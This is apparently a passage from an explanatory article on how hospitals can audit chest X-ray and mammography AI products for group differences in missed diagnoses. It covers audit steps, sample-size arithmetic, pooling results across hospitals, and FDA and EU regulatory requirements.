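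Having a radiologist re-read the X-rays can't find disease that the radiologist also misses. A CT scan shows more than an X-ray, and *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans of 940 patients to check a chest X-ray product. But a hospital has CT scans only of patients whose doctors ordered one, and these patients may be sicker than the rest.

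### How a hospital would look for a gap

A hospital could audit a model in five steps:

1. Record the software version and freeze the threshold.
2. Run the model silently, so that its output cannot influence the doctors whose diagnoses will serve as the reference.
3. Draw a random sample of patients, including patients the model cleared, and have radiologists label their images without seeing the output.
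4. Calculate the underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates for each group, with confidence intervals.
5. Repeat the audit after a software update, a new X-ray machine or a change in the patients the hospital serves.

An update can change what a product's scores mean. Chen and colleagues describe an update that raised one tuberculosis product's median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. They recommend running the new version alongside the old one before switching, and keeping a way to go back.

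Between audits, a hospital can track the share of patients in each group that the model marks as healthy, which needs no new labels. A sudden rise among women would be a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that more healthy women had come in. Hospitals can also check whether a model processes their images differently from images collected elsewhere. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Local AI Development*, did this with about 2,000 X-rays of southern African miners. A public tuberculosis model separated sick from healthy patients in international images, but it grouped the miners' X-rays together whether or not they showed tuberculosis. Such a check can warn of a problem, but it doesn't give an error rate for any group.

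### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose the true underdiagnosis rate is 20% in men and 23% in women. A standard formula gives the number of sick patients the hospital needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77] / (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many patients.

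| True underdiagnosis rates | Sick patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 23% | 2,940 |

These numbers apply when each patient has one image. If each patient has four images and the model's errors on them have a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs 2.5 times as many images, or about 7,350 in each group.

A large hospital can collect 2,940 sick men and 2,940 sick women, but collecting that many patients from a small group would take too long. A hospital with Stanford's mix of patients would have to take about 126,000 X-rays to include 2,940 sick Black women, which would take more than eight years at the rate the Stanford collection grew. Comparing them with a much larger group would reduce the number needed to about 1,540, but that would still take over four years, and the vendor would probably have updated the software by then.

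Hospitals could measure the gap more precisely by pooling their results. A hospital with 150 sick patients in each group can measure it only to within about 9 percentage points, while twenty such hospitals together could measure it to within about 2. They would need to share only the number of sick patients in each group and how many of them the model cleared, not the images. But they would have to use the same software version, threshold and definition of disease. They would also have to calculate the gap within each hospital before averaging, so that a difference between hospitals does not look like a difference between groups.

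A pooled average describes how the product performs overall and can hide gaps at individual hospitals. If the model misses disease more often in women at half the hospitals and in men at the other half, the average gap could be zero. Pooling also helps less when disease is rare. For example, five screening services together had only about 20 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity.

### What regulators ask for

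In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. MIT reported that the agency had approved 882 AI devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. The FDA's list of these devices passed 1,200 in 2025.

Derek Nguyen, who led the study of false alarms in Black women, says in The ASCO Post's *Patient Characteristics May Impact Results of AI Algorithm Interpreted Screening Mammograms* that the FDA does not require companies to validate their software on diverse data. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that developers test a model on data independent of its training data, report results for groups such as sex, age and race, and plan how to monitor performance after sale.

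The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears, but these do not always give error rates by sex or race, so a hospital may have to ask the vendor for them. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Nguyen advises hospitals to ask about the age and ethnic diversity of the training data and compare it with their own patients. This comparison helps identify risks, but a model trained on a diverse population can still have different error rates for different groups.

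Miró Catalina and colleagues point out that the European Union's rules for medical devices do not specifically require companies to test a tool on outside patients before selling it. The EU's AI Act will also require developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to use data that represent the intended patients, check the data for bias and monitor the system after sale. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for specific groups.

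These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

According to Chen and colleagues, the World Health Organization already recommends that tuberculosis programmes calibrate the thresholds of their imaging software locally and monitor the software. Qin and colleagues call for an impartial centre to evaluate new versions as companies release them. It could test a product on a large, diverse set of patients, but each hospital would still have to find the patients its own software had wrongly cleared.
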